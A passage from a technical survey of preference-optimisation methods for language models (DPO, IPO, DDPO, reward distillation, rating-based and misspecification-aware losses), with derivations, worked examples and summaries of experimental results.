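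DIPO takes more compute than DDPO because it needs new responses and new judgements throughout training. Its weights also change with the policy, whereas DDPO's stay fixed.

### Results with simulated and real AI labels

Most of the DDPO experiments start with a dataset of labels treated as correct, flip 40% of them at random to imitate a biased AI judge, and restore the correct label for 20% of the pairs. DDPO is compared with ordinary DPO trained on the same mixture of labels, and with an oracle, which is DPO trained only on correct labels. In the last row, judgements from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, replace the random flips. All figures are win rates in per cent, measured at a sampling temperature of 0.1 except for film reviews.

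| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Forum summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue (HH) | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, labels from a small model | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

DDPO recovers most of the performance lost to wrong labels. At higher temperatures, it did slightly better than the oracle on summaries (63.9% against 62.1%) and about as well on dialogue. Since the oracle has only correct labels, differences of this size are probably noise.

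The first three rows provide little evidence about the biases of actual AI judges. Random flips aren't biased towards long answers, Markdown or the judge's own style, and rDPO can correct them without any human labels if the developer knows the flip rate. For film reviews, the "human" labels also came from a model, GPT-4o-mini. The summaries and the dialogue in the third row used the original human labels.

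The experiments also lack a test of DPO on the human labels alone. About 25 labels with a 40% flip rate are as informative as one clean label, so the AI labels on 80% of the pairs added about as much information as human labels on another 3% would have, beyond the 20% that already had them. Much of DDPO's advantage over the mixture may come from largely cancelling the noisy AI labels, and discarding those labels would have the same effect.

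The last row is more realistic, because a model's errors can follow a pattern. The "human" labels in that row came from a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which agreed with the small one on 62% of pairs and also judged the results. DDPO closed about 60% of the gap to the oracle. This is evidence that the correction can recover one judge's preferences from another's, although two related models may not differ in the same way that a model differs from people.

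DIPO's gains were smaller. On film reviews, the win rate was 79.9% for IPO on mixed labels, 87.4% for DIPO and 96.4% for the oracle. Sampled IPO, a version that trains on fixed pairs without the correction, reached 86.8% on the reviews and did slightly better than DIPO on summaries with flipped labels. In a test with labels from two real models, which agreed on 78% of pairs, DIPO was ahead at low temperature (79.0% against 76.7%) and behind at high temperature (67.8% against 74.6%). In this test, gpt-oss-20b stood in for the human, and the weaker judge was Qwen3-30B, which had stood in for people in the DDPO test.

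DIPO+ adds a second estimate based only on the human labels, which amounts to $\lambda = 0.5$ in the earlier notation. It beat DIPO in every test, raising the win rate on summaries with flipped labels from 71.7% to 77.6% at low temperature. Giving a noisy judge less weight should help, as it does in the worked example. But DIPO+ adds the two estimates without dividing by two. If $\beta$ stays the same, this also halves the relative strength of the KL penalty, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

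None of these tests included human evaluation of the trained models. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) did, but for a different kind of machine label, derived from a language model's internal activations. Four annotators compared DPO models trained on these labels with models trained on 50,000 original HH labels. The models trained on machine labels lost 61% of comparisons for one base model and 65% for the other. With IPO instead of DPO, the models trained on machine labels did better than those trained on the original labels.

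## Choosing a loss when each pair has few labels

The corrections so far concern what labels should average to over many judgements, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. With one label, as with a 100–0 vote, no finite implicit reward difference $\Delta = \beta m_\theta$ maximises the likelihood, because the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows.

The estimated log-odds can be infinite even when a pair has several labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and five people chosen at random vote. All five agree with probability $0.8^5 + 0.2^5 = 0.328$, so about a third of such pairs have infinite estimated log-odds, although the true value is 1.386. With ten votes, the proportion is still 11%.

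The KL penalty does not prevent this, even though its purpose is to keep the policy near the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that after a unanimous vote, the optimal policy never gives the losing response, whatever the value of $\beta$. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extend the point to a whole dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every policy that minimises the DPO loss then gives the rejected responses zero probability. It must give the chosen responses a probability above zero, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not where it ends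 up.

Real networks share parameters across pairs, which helps when each pair has few labels. If the labels on a thousand similar pairs split 80 to 20 and the network can't tell the pairs apart, its best fit is 80%, as if the labels were repeated votes on one pair. But a network with billions of parameters can often learn each pair separately. The strength of the preference then depends largely on when training stops, as with Olmo 3's pairs.

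Reward models in two-stage RLHF have the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this harms RLHF less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it fits the policy directly.

### IPO's squared loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a general objective,

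$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the sampling policy and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for. The log-odds give a rise in the vote from 99% to 99.63% the same value as a rise from 50% to 73%. IPO, the method on which DIPO builds, sets $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. A response's reward is then its average win rate against responses from $\mu$, or against those of the reference policy in the version that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives. This reward always lies between 0 and 1.

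The same algebra as for DPO gives the optimal log-ratio between two responses:

$$m^*(y,y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\beta}.$$

If A and B are the only responses and a share $p$ of judges prefers A, their average win rates differ by $p - \tfrac12$, however often $\mu$ produces each of them. The target is therefore $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$.

The developer doesn't know $p$, so IPO fits a squared loss to the individual labels:

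$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

To check that this loss has its minimum in the right place, let $m$ be the log-ratio of A to B. A label for B reverses the sign of $m$, so the average loss is $p\,(m - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2 + (1-p)(-m - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $m = (2p-1)/(2\beta) = (p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. The table shows the targets for $\beta = 0.1$. The last column assumes that the reference policy gives A and B equal probability.

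| Share preferring A | DPO log-ratio | IPO log-ratio | How often the IPO policy answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 99.26% |
| 100% | infinite | 5 | 99.33% |

IPO also gives an unbiased estimate of its target, even from few labels. For a pair with a true share of 80%, a single label gives 5 four times in five and −5 otherwise, which averages exactly 3. This single-label estimate is finite but very noisy, with a standard deviation of 4. No estimator of the log-odds can be unbiased with a fixed number of votes, because the average of any function of those votes is a polynomial in $p$, and the log-odds are not a polynomial.

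### What IPO gives up

With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference, IPO turns an 80/20 vote into a 57/43 policy, whereas DPO kept it at 80/20, because IPO's target is no longer a log-odds. Matching the vote would take a $\beta$ of about 0.22 for this pair and 0.18 for a pair that splits 90/10, so no single $\beta$ reproduces the vote shares across pairs.

IPO also compresses strong preferences. It sets nearly the same target for a response that 1% of judges prefer as for one that almost nobody prefers. If every judge rejects B, perhaps because it is dangerous, the IPO policy in the table still produces B 0.7% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would lower this figure but would also let the policy move further from the reference policy on every other pair.

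Because the target is a fixed distance from the reference, a policy can have zero loss on a pair and still favour the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens when the reference's log-ratio favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 5, so if the reference's log-ratio favours the rejected response by 6, a policy with zero loss still makes that response $e^{6-5} \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the chosen one.

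Fisch and colleagues also object that, under IPO, adding a label that favours a response can reduce its lead. Suppose the data record one win for A over B and one for B over C. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO sets both log-ratios to 5, so A leads C by 10. Adding a win for A over C reduces that lead to 6.7, which is IPO's correct target. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the average win rates of A and C against an even mixture of the three are 5/6 and 1/6, and the difference divided by 0.1 is 6.7. The lead was 10 before because the data had no comparison of A with C. IPO's derivation assumes that both responses are independent draws from $\mu$, and a dataset that pairs each prompt's best response with its worst violates this.

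*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic test in which DPO overfitted a small set of actions and IPO did not. Results on language models are mixed. IPO did much better than DPO in the label-flipping experiments, where overfitting may have hurt DPO. But in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got good results from IPO only after they divided by response length, raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.8 and used a tenth of DPO's learning rate.

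### Likelihood displacement and DPO-Positive

DPO and IPO both depend only on how the ratio between the probabilities of two responses changes. The chosen response can therefore lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses proportionally more. Kim, Bai and colleagues observed this effect, which is called likelihood displacement. Viano and colleagues credit the name to Razin and colleagues (2024).

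In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use the DPO loss to bound a policy's accuracy, meaning how often the policy has raised the probability of a judge's preferred response relative to the other one. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the average loss exceeds its minimum. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, for example, accuracy can be up to 20 percentage points below the best possible. The bound does not cover the probability of either response on its own, so Wills and colleagues do not treat this accuracy as a full measure of answer quality.

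Fisch and colleagues show how displacement can arise in a very simple model that picks each word independently. Suppose the model has five equally likely words, the chosen response is "the film is great" and the rejected one is "the film is dull". The shared words cancel in $m_\theta$, so DPO raises only the score of "great" and lowers only the score of "dull". But as "great" becomes more likely, "the", "film" and "is" become less likely. The chosen sentence's probability rises from 0.16% to 0.22% and then falls, reaching 0.007% when $m_\theta = 6$. At that point, 57% of the model's four-word outputs are "great great great great". With $\beta = 0.1$, this policy still implies only a 65% chance that a judge prefers the chosen response, so training on a single label keeps increasing $m_\theta$.

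A language model picks words in context, so it need not collapse in this way. But the simpler model illustrates a more general result. Within the same setting, Fisch and colleagues derive that the chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are more alike. Stopping training early limits the damage on such pairs but underfits pairs whose responses are more distinct.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference:

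$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[m_\theta - \lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)\right].$$

In the film example at $m_\theta = 6$, the chosen sentence is 23 times less probable than under the reference model, a log ratio of about 3.1. With $\lambda = 5$, the quantity in square brackets falls from 6 to about −9.6, so the loss now favours raising the chosen sentence's probability back towards its reference value. The penalty does not limit how far the rejected response's probability can fall, so a single label can still make $m_\theta$ infinite.

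The penalty can also introduce bias, because the chosen response should sometimes lose probability. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, which is below 1 whenever the reward $r$ is less than $\beta\log Z(x)$. If both responses are poor, even the better one should become less likely, but DPO-Positive penalises that decrease. Viano and colleagues explain that a model should imitate both responses in a good pair and avoid both in a bad one, but a preference label does not distinguish these cases.

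### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model without bringing back reinforcement learning. They first fit a reward $\hat r$ to the labels and then train the policy's implicit reward to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - \beta\, m_\theta(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $m_\theta(y_1,y_2)$ is the policy's log-ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$, relative to the reference. If the reward model scores A above B by 1.386, the target for this log-ratio is 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$, the same target as in DPO when 80% of labels prefer A. Distillation keeps the log-odds as the target but makes it finite. IPO uses the same loss but sets the reward difference to one half for every pair.

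The reward model can be larger than the policy, score each response once before policy training begins, and score unlabelled pairs. If the pairs cover all possible responses, minimising the distillation loss yields the optimal policy for $\hat r$. But the method relies on a good reward model, and the reward model learns from the same single labels. Early stopping or other regularisation keeps its rewards finite, so the quality of the estimate depends on those choices.

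In their main test, Fisch and colleagues used a reward model, the "oracle", to label every pair of forum summaries. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, and tuned $\beta$ for DPO and the corresponding setting for IPO. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods achieved higher oracle rewards than DPO and IPO. When it won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

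All the labels in this test agreed with the oracle. The bias came from which pairs entered the dataset, so the result does not show that distillation removes annotators' shared preference for long answers. Fisch and colleagues also trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases. Combining these models with a pessimistic penalty worked best on data favouring short summaries, where the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. A developer would have to know that length was the problem before building such a set of models.

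Without an introduced bias, distillation improved only slightly on DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the win rate against the fine-tuned model was 64.2% for DPO, 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 65.8% for distillation from five. In a direct comparison, DPO and single-model distillation each won 48.2% of the time.

### Using ratings and margins

Ratings can supply some of what the missing votes would have shown. An 80/20 vote and a 99/1 vote imply different reward gaps, but a single label for A looks the same in both cases. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, note that some developers already ask annotators whether a response is significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Their method, ODPO, turns such information into an offset:

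$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta - \alpha f(s_w - s_l)\big)\big],$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $f$ is an increasing function. BA-DPO uses an offset to explain away part of a vote. ODPO uses one to demand a larger reward difference where the scores are further apart. With an offset of 2, the gradient weight at $\Delta = 3$ is 0.27, compared with 0.05 under DPO, so training continues to widen the gap. The offset does not make the optimum finite, because a single label still favours an ever larger $\Delta$.

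Amini and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using training sets of 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. ODPO produced 100%, 66% and 100%, respectively, of the policies with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. The sentiment classifier that measured the reward also supplied the offsets, so ODPO had information that DPO lacked. When they took the offsets from human ratings of summaries, ODPO had a higher average win rate against human-written summaries than DPO did.

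Viano and colleagues propose two ways to use ratings. One of them, RDPO, subtracts $\tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat d$ inside the DPO loss, where $\hat d$ is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. With many votes, the implicit reward difference converges to the log-odds plus $\tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}$ times the rating gap. If the ratings equal the true rewards and $\beta_1 = \beta$, this sum counts the same preference twice, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

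ML-RDPO instead treats the rating gap as a second, noisy measurement of the reward difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{(\hat d - \Delta)^2}{2V}\right],$$

where $V$ is the variance of the error in the rating gap. This loss has a finite minimum even with one label. If the ratings put A ahead by 1.386 and $V = 1$, a label for A gives an estimated reward difference of 1.56 and a label for B gives 0.71. Developers can also use the loss when only some pairs have ratings.

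In theory, ratings help most when preferences are strong. If the true reward gap is 7, judges pick the worse response about once in 1,100 comparisons, so even a thousand labels may all agree and leave the gap undetermined. Viano and colleagues report that all known offline methods that use only labels need exponentially more data as the largest possible reward grows. ML-RDPO avoids this exponential growth if the ratings are accurate enough. The proofs also consider only policies with bounded reward differences. The guarantee that RDPO does about as well as DPO when ratings are poor depends on choosing $\beta_1$ to match their accuracy.

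Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six model-benchmark combinations. Most methods used $\beta = 0.1$, and RDPO also used $\beta_1 = 0.1$. By the paper's theorem, RDPO's two settings together correspond to a KL penalty of 0.05, so some of its advantage over DPO could come from weaker regularisation. When the experimenters swapped up to 30% of the ratings, performance was almost unaffected at $\beta_1 = 0.1$ but fell quickly at $\beta_1 = 0.025$. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half of the pairs lacked ratings.

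The ratings came from the UltraFeedback dataset, where GPT-4 scored the responses and those scores also determined the preference labels. The ratings and labels are therefore not independent, although ML-RDPO assumes they are. A bias in GPT-4's scoring, such as higher scores for certain formatting, affects both the labels and the rating gaps.

### Ratio matching

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, keep DPO's target but change how the loss penalises errors. Write $R = e^{-\Delta}$ for the odds, according to the policy, that a judge prefers the rejected response. Their method, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), minimises

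$$\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R)\big]$$

for a strictly convex function $h$. One choice of $h$ gives DPO. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, every choice leads to the same policy as DPO, so the choice affects only how training weights different pairs.

This equivalence does not hold with one label per pair. For the version that Kim, Bae and colleagues recommend, a label increases $\Delta$ with a force of

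$$\tfrac14\big(e^{-(\lambda+1)\Delta} + e^{\lambda\Delta}\big),$$

where the developer sets $\lambda$. At $\lambda = -0.5$ the force fades as $\Delta$ grows, much as it does in DPO. At $\lambda = 0$ it levels off, and above zero it increases. The loss on a single label then has no lower bound, and the policy becomes more extreme even faster than under DPO.

The recommended version nevertheless did well in experiments. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it gave a 2.8-billion-parameter model a win rate of 57.0% against the dataset's preferred responses, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and more varied answers. The win rates in this test are all multiples of half a point, so it may have used 200 prompts. If so, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On forum summaries, the win rate was 61.0%, compared with 47.0% for DPO.

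### KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs, so developers can train on individual responses that users marked as good or bad. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that KTO maximises a utility based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. Let $s$ be $\sigma$ applied to the implicit reward minus a reference point. If a share $q$ of the marks on a response are good and both kinds have equal weight, the average loss is $q(1-s) + (1-q)s$. This is linear in $s$, so any majority of good marks pushes $s$ to 1 and any majority of bad marks pushes it to 0, however many marks the developer collects.

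SimPO drops the reference policy, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. With an 80% vote and a margin of 1, the fitted score difference is 2.15 instead of the true log-odds of 1.386. ORPO also drops the reference policy, and combines a preference term with ordinary imitation of the chosen responses. The imitation term discourages lowering the probability of chosen responses, but it also teaches the model to copy features of those responses that had nothing to do with the vote.

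| Loss | Data needed | Quantity estimated | Main assumption | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs and a reference policy | Log-odds of preference | Bradley–Terry | Becomes certain on unanimous pairs |
| IPO | Pairs and a reference policy | Difference in average win rate | Both responses are independent draws from one policy | Compresses strong preferences |
| KTO | Responses marked good or bad, and a reference policy | Which mark is more common | People's utility has the assumed form | Turns any majority into certainty |
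| SimPO | Pairs | Log-odds inflated by a margin | Log-probability per token measures quality | Overstates preferences; no pull towards a reference |
| ORPO | Pairs | A compromise between imitation and preference | Chosen responses are worth imitating | Copies irrelevant features of chosen responses |
| BPO | Pairs and a reference policy | Log-odds, as in DPO | Bradley–Terry | Can exceed DPO's overconfidence on single labels |

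Kim, Bae and colleagues collected results for all six methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured by length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2. BPO reached 55.9%, SimPO 53.7%, DPO 48.2%, IPO 46.8%, ORPO 38.1% and KTO 34.1%. The BPO run used SimPO's score in place of DPO's log-ratio, so only its 2.2-point lead over SimPO comes from the change of loss. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, IPO scored slightly higher than DPO, 36.6% against 35.2%.

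As in the label-flipping experiments, win rates don't measure how accurately a method estimates preferences. For example, SimPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 even though SimPO's margin distorts the estimates. The comparison is also unfavourable to KTO, because the training data came in pairs and KTO's main advantage is that it can use unpaired data.

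## When the model cannot represent the true reward

Changing the loss cannot fully correct the estimate if no setting of the policy's parameters matches the judges' preferences. The DPO derivation assumes that the policy class (the set of policies that training can reach) contains every distribution over responses. Real networks do not meet this assumption, and many developers restrict the class further by training only some of the layers or a small set of added weights.

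Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that a limited policy class can bias DPO even with unlimited clean data. Their analysis assumes that all judges share one true reward, choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and never mislabel a pair.

### DPO as a weighted projection

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express at a given $\beta$. On each pair, the average DPO loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the true preference probability $p^*$ and the probability $p_r$ that the policy's implicit reward $r$ predicts. With unlimited data, DPO therefore finds

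$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

where $n(x,y,y')$ is the number of times judges compared that pair. This is a projection, since it picks the member of $\mathcal{R}$ closest to the true reward, with frequently compared pairs counting for more.

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts do not matter, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. If $\mathcal{R}$ does not contain the true reward, none of its members fits every pair, and the counts determine which pairs the solution fits well. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions multiplies every count by ten and does not change the solution.

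The true reward is unlikely to be exactly in $\mathcal{R}$. Gopalan (2025) explains in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on the same work, that a reward function has to score every possible response to every possible prompt, and even billions of weights can express only a small part of that variety. How much this matters depends on how close the policy can get, which Wills and colleagues also treat as the key question about DPO's predictions.

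### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1.

Suppose $\beta = 2$ and judges compare only responses 1 and 3. They prefer response 1 in 73% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 1. The policy's implicit reward difference for this pair is $\beta\theta = 2\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta = 0.5$ and fits the votes perfectly. But the same parameter that raises the probability of response 1 lowers that of response 2, the best of the three, from 33% to 19%. The average reward falls to 0.88.

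If judges compare only responses 1 and 2, they prefer response 2 with log-odds of 1. The implicit reward difference is now $2\beta\theta = 4\theta$, so $\theta = -0.25$ and the average reward rises to 1.09. The table adds other cases, and its last column gives the average reward minus the KL penalty. Both DPO and two-stage training are meant to maximise this objective.

| Responses compared | $\theta$ | Probability of response 1 | Probability of response 2 | Average reward | After KL penalty |
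|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 51% | 19% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 25% | 42% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.00 | 9% | 67% | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.21 | 27% | 41% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Best possible $\theta$ | −0.33 | 23% | 45% | 1.13 | 1.06 |

Comparing only 2 and 3 gives the highest average reward, but the policy moves further from the reference than the reward justifies at this $\beta$. When judges compare all the pairs, the direction of the error depends on how often they compare each pair. If they compare 1 with 2 as often as 2 with 3, the policy moves the wrong way once comparisons of 1 with 3 make up more than about 65% of the data.

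This failure goes beyond likelihood displacement, because the policy favours response 1 over response 2 although judges prefer response 2. When judges compare only responses 1 and 3, the failure also does not show in the training loss, which reaches the lowest value any policy could achieve on those data.

The reference policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference does. Poor coverage therefore does not explain the result. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage, the condition Song and colleagues used in their guarantee for DPO, is not sufficient for DPO to perform well. The two results are compatible because the guarantee also depends on the error in the implicit reward, which stays large when the policy class is too limited.

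Balancing the comparisons nearly solves the problem in this example, but not in every case. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO can miss the best available policy even when both responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference. According to Gopalan and colleagues, DPO leaves the policy unchanged in that counterexample.

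### Why a separate reward model can help

Two-stage training does not require the reward to have the form of a policy. In the example, a reward model with a separate number for each response can learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0 exactly. The proportions of the pairs do not matter with unlimited data, although judges must compare response 2 with at least one of the others. The second stage then finds the $\theta$ that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, which is $-0.33$.

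With an accurate reward model, this search can't reduce the average reward. The reference policy is one of the available policies and has no KL penalty, so the second stage selects another policy only if the gain in average reward is at least as large as that policy's KL penalty.

The advantage disappears if the reward model has the same limitation as the policy. Suppose it can represent only rewards of the form $a$, $-a$ and 0. Fitting it to comparisons of 1 and 3 gives $a = 1$, and the second stage then gives $\theta = 0.5$, the same as DPO. Shi and colleagues analyse the general case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and compare methods by the true average reward minus the KL penalty.

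| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win; equal if both models can express the same rewards |

Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy is limited, online DPO, which samples new pairs during training, can still fall short of two-stage training, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss follow the two-stage objective. When the policy and the reward model have the same limitation, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and two-stage training, because the new pairs shift the fit towards responses that the current policy produces.

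Shi and colleagues tested these cases with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using a public reward model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, two-stage training outperformed online DPO. When they restricted the learned reward model to its last block and output layer, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better when both models were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

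These results match the theory, but in the first case the two-stage method had the unusual advantage of using the true reward as its reward model. The test therefore does not show that a reward model learned from preferences would be accurate enough. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model may also explain why DPO outperformed PPO in some of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments.

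### Is the reward easier to learn than the policy?

Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so it isn't obvious why it should be more accurate than the reward implied by the policy itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that training a policy against a reward model and training it directly on preferences give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, optimisation is exact and the policy class contains the solution. They also note that a reward model cannot add information to the preference data it was trained on.

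Yet two-stage training did better in their experiments on forum summaries. They gave both methods the same starting checkpoint, preference data and optimiser. For the two-stage version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the learned reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those from offline DPO. Applying the same training to a policy already trained with offline DPO improved that policy further, without new human labels.

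They considered several explanations, including the value of fresh samples and better control of the KL penalty, and found evidence that none accounts for the whole gap. They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a simple reward may need fewer labels to learn than the policy that maximises it, even when both use the same network.

Shi and colleagues show where the extra difficulty comes from. A language model has to choose the first token before the rest of the answer exists, so the optimal policy depends on how good the continuations will be. It multiplies the reference probability of a token by $e^{q/\beta}$, up to normalisation, where

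$$q = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations from }\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Suppose a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta = 1$. If the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time after one first token and 10% of the time after another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by $(0.9e + 0.1)/(0.1e + 0.9)$, or about 2.2. The policy's first-token probabilities therefore have to reflect these success rates, while a reward model only has to classify the final answer as correct or wrong.

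Experiments are consistent with this account. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than rewards computed from a policy's token probabilities, and that measuring those probabilities relative to the reference, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Shi and colleagues also found that reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as they reduced the training set from 9,000 pairs to 1,000.

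Shi and colleagues prove this advantage in labels for a narrower case, two-token answers where only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the reward. After $n$ labels, the reward model's squared error is at most on the order of $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least on the order of $d/n$. Ignoring constants, these are 0.00007 and 0.001 when $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n$ is a million. But the smaller figure requires a search for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical. For a computationally efficient method, they guarantee only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.008, which is worse than DPO's figure. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range the efficient method's guaranteed error is always larger than DPO's lower bound, so the proof shows no advantage for the efficient method.

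None of this guarantees an accurate reward model, since a bias that annotators share would distort it just as it distorts DPO.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a way to get closer to the two-stage solution without training a reward model. They start with the case where $\beta$ is so large that the policy stays near the reference. Two-stage training then gives approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

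where $\theta_0$ is the reference policy's parameters, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy changes as the parameters move. The expectation also averages over prompts.

The reward affects this solution only through the expectation on the right. In the three-response example, the gradients of the log-probabilities at the reference are 1, −1 and 0, so the expectation is $(r_1 - r_2)/3$. Since $F = 2/3$, the solution is $\theta^* \approx (r_1 - r_2)/(2\beta) = -0.25$. Changing the reward of response 3 or adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 does not change this solution.

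AuxDPO uses this freedom. It gives every response an auxiliary variable $\delta$ that helps to explain the votes but has no effect on the two-stage solution. The variables must therefore satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The values that satisfy this condition form a null space. In the example, the null space contains all values with $\delta_1 = \delta_2$ and any $\delta_3$. With $\theta = -0.25$, the policy's implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a constant. Adding 1.5 to the first two gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can therefore fit every pair without moving $\theta$ from −0.25, however often judges compare each pair.

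For a dataset of $n$ pairs, the loss replaces the strict condition with a penalty:

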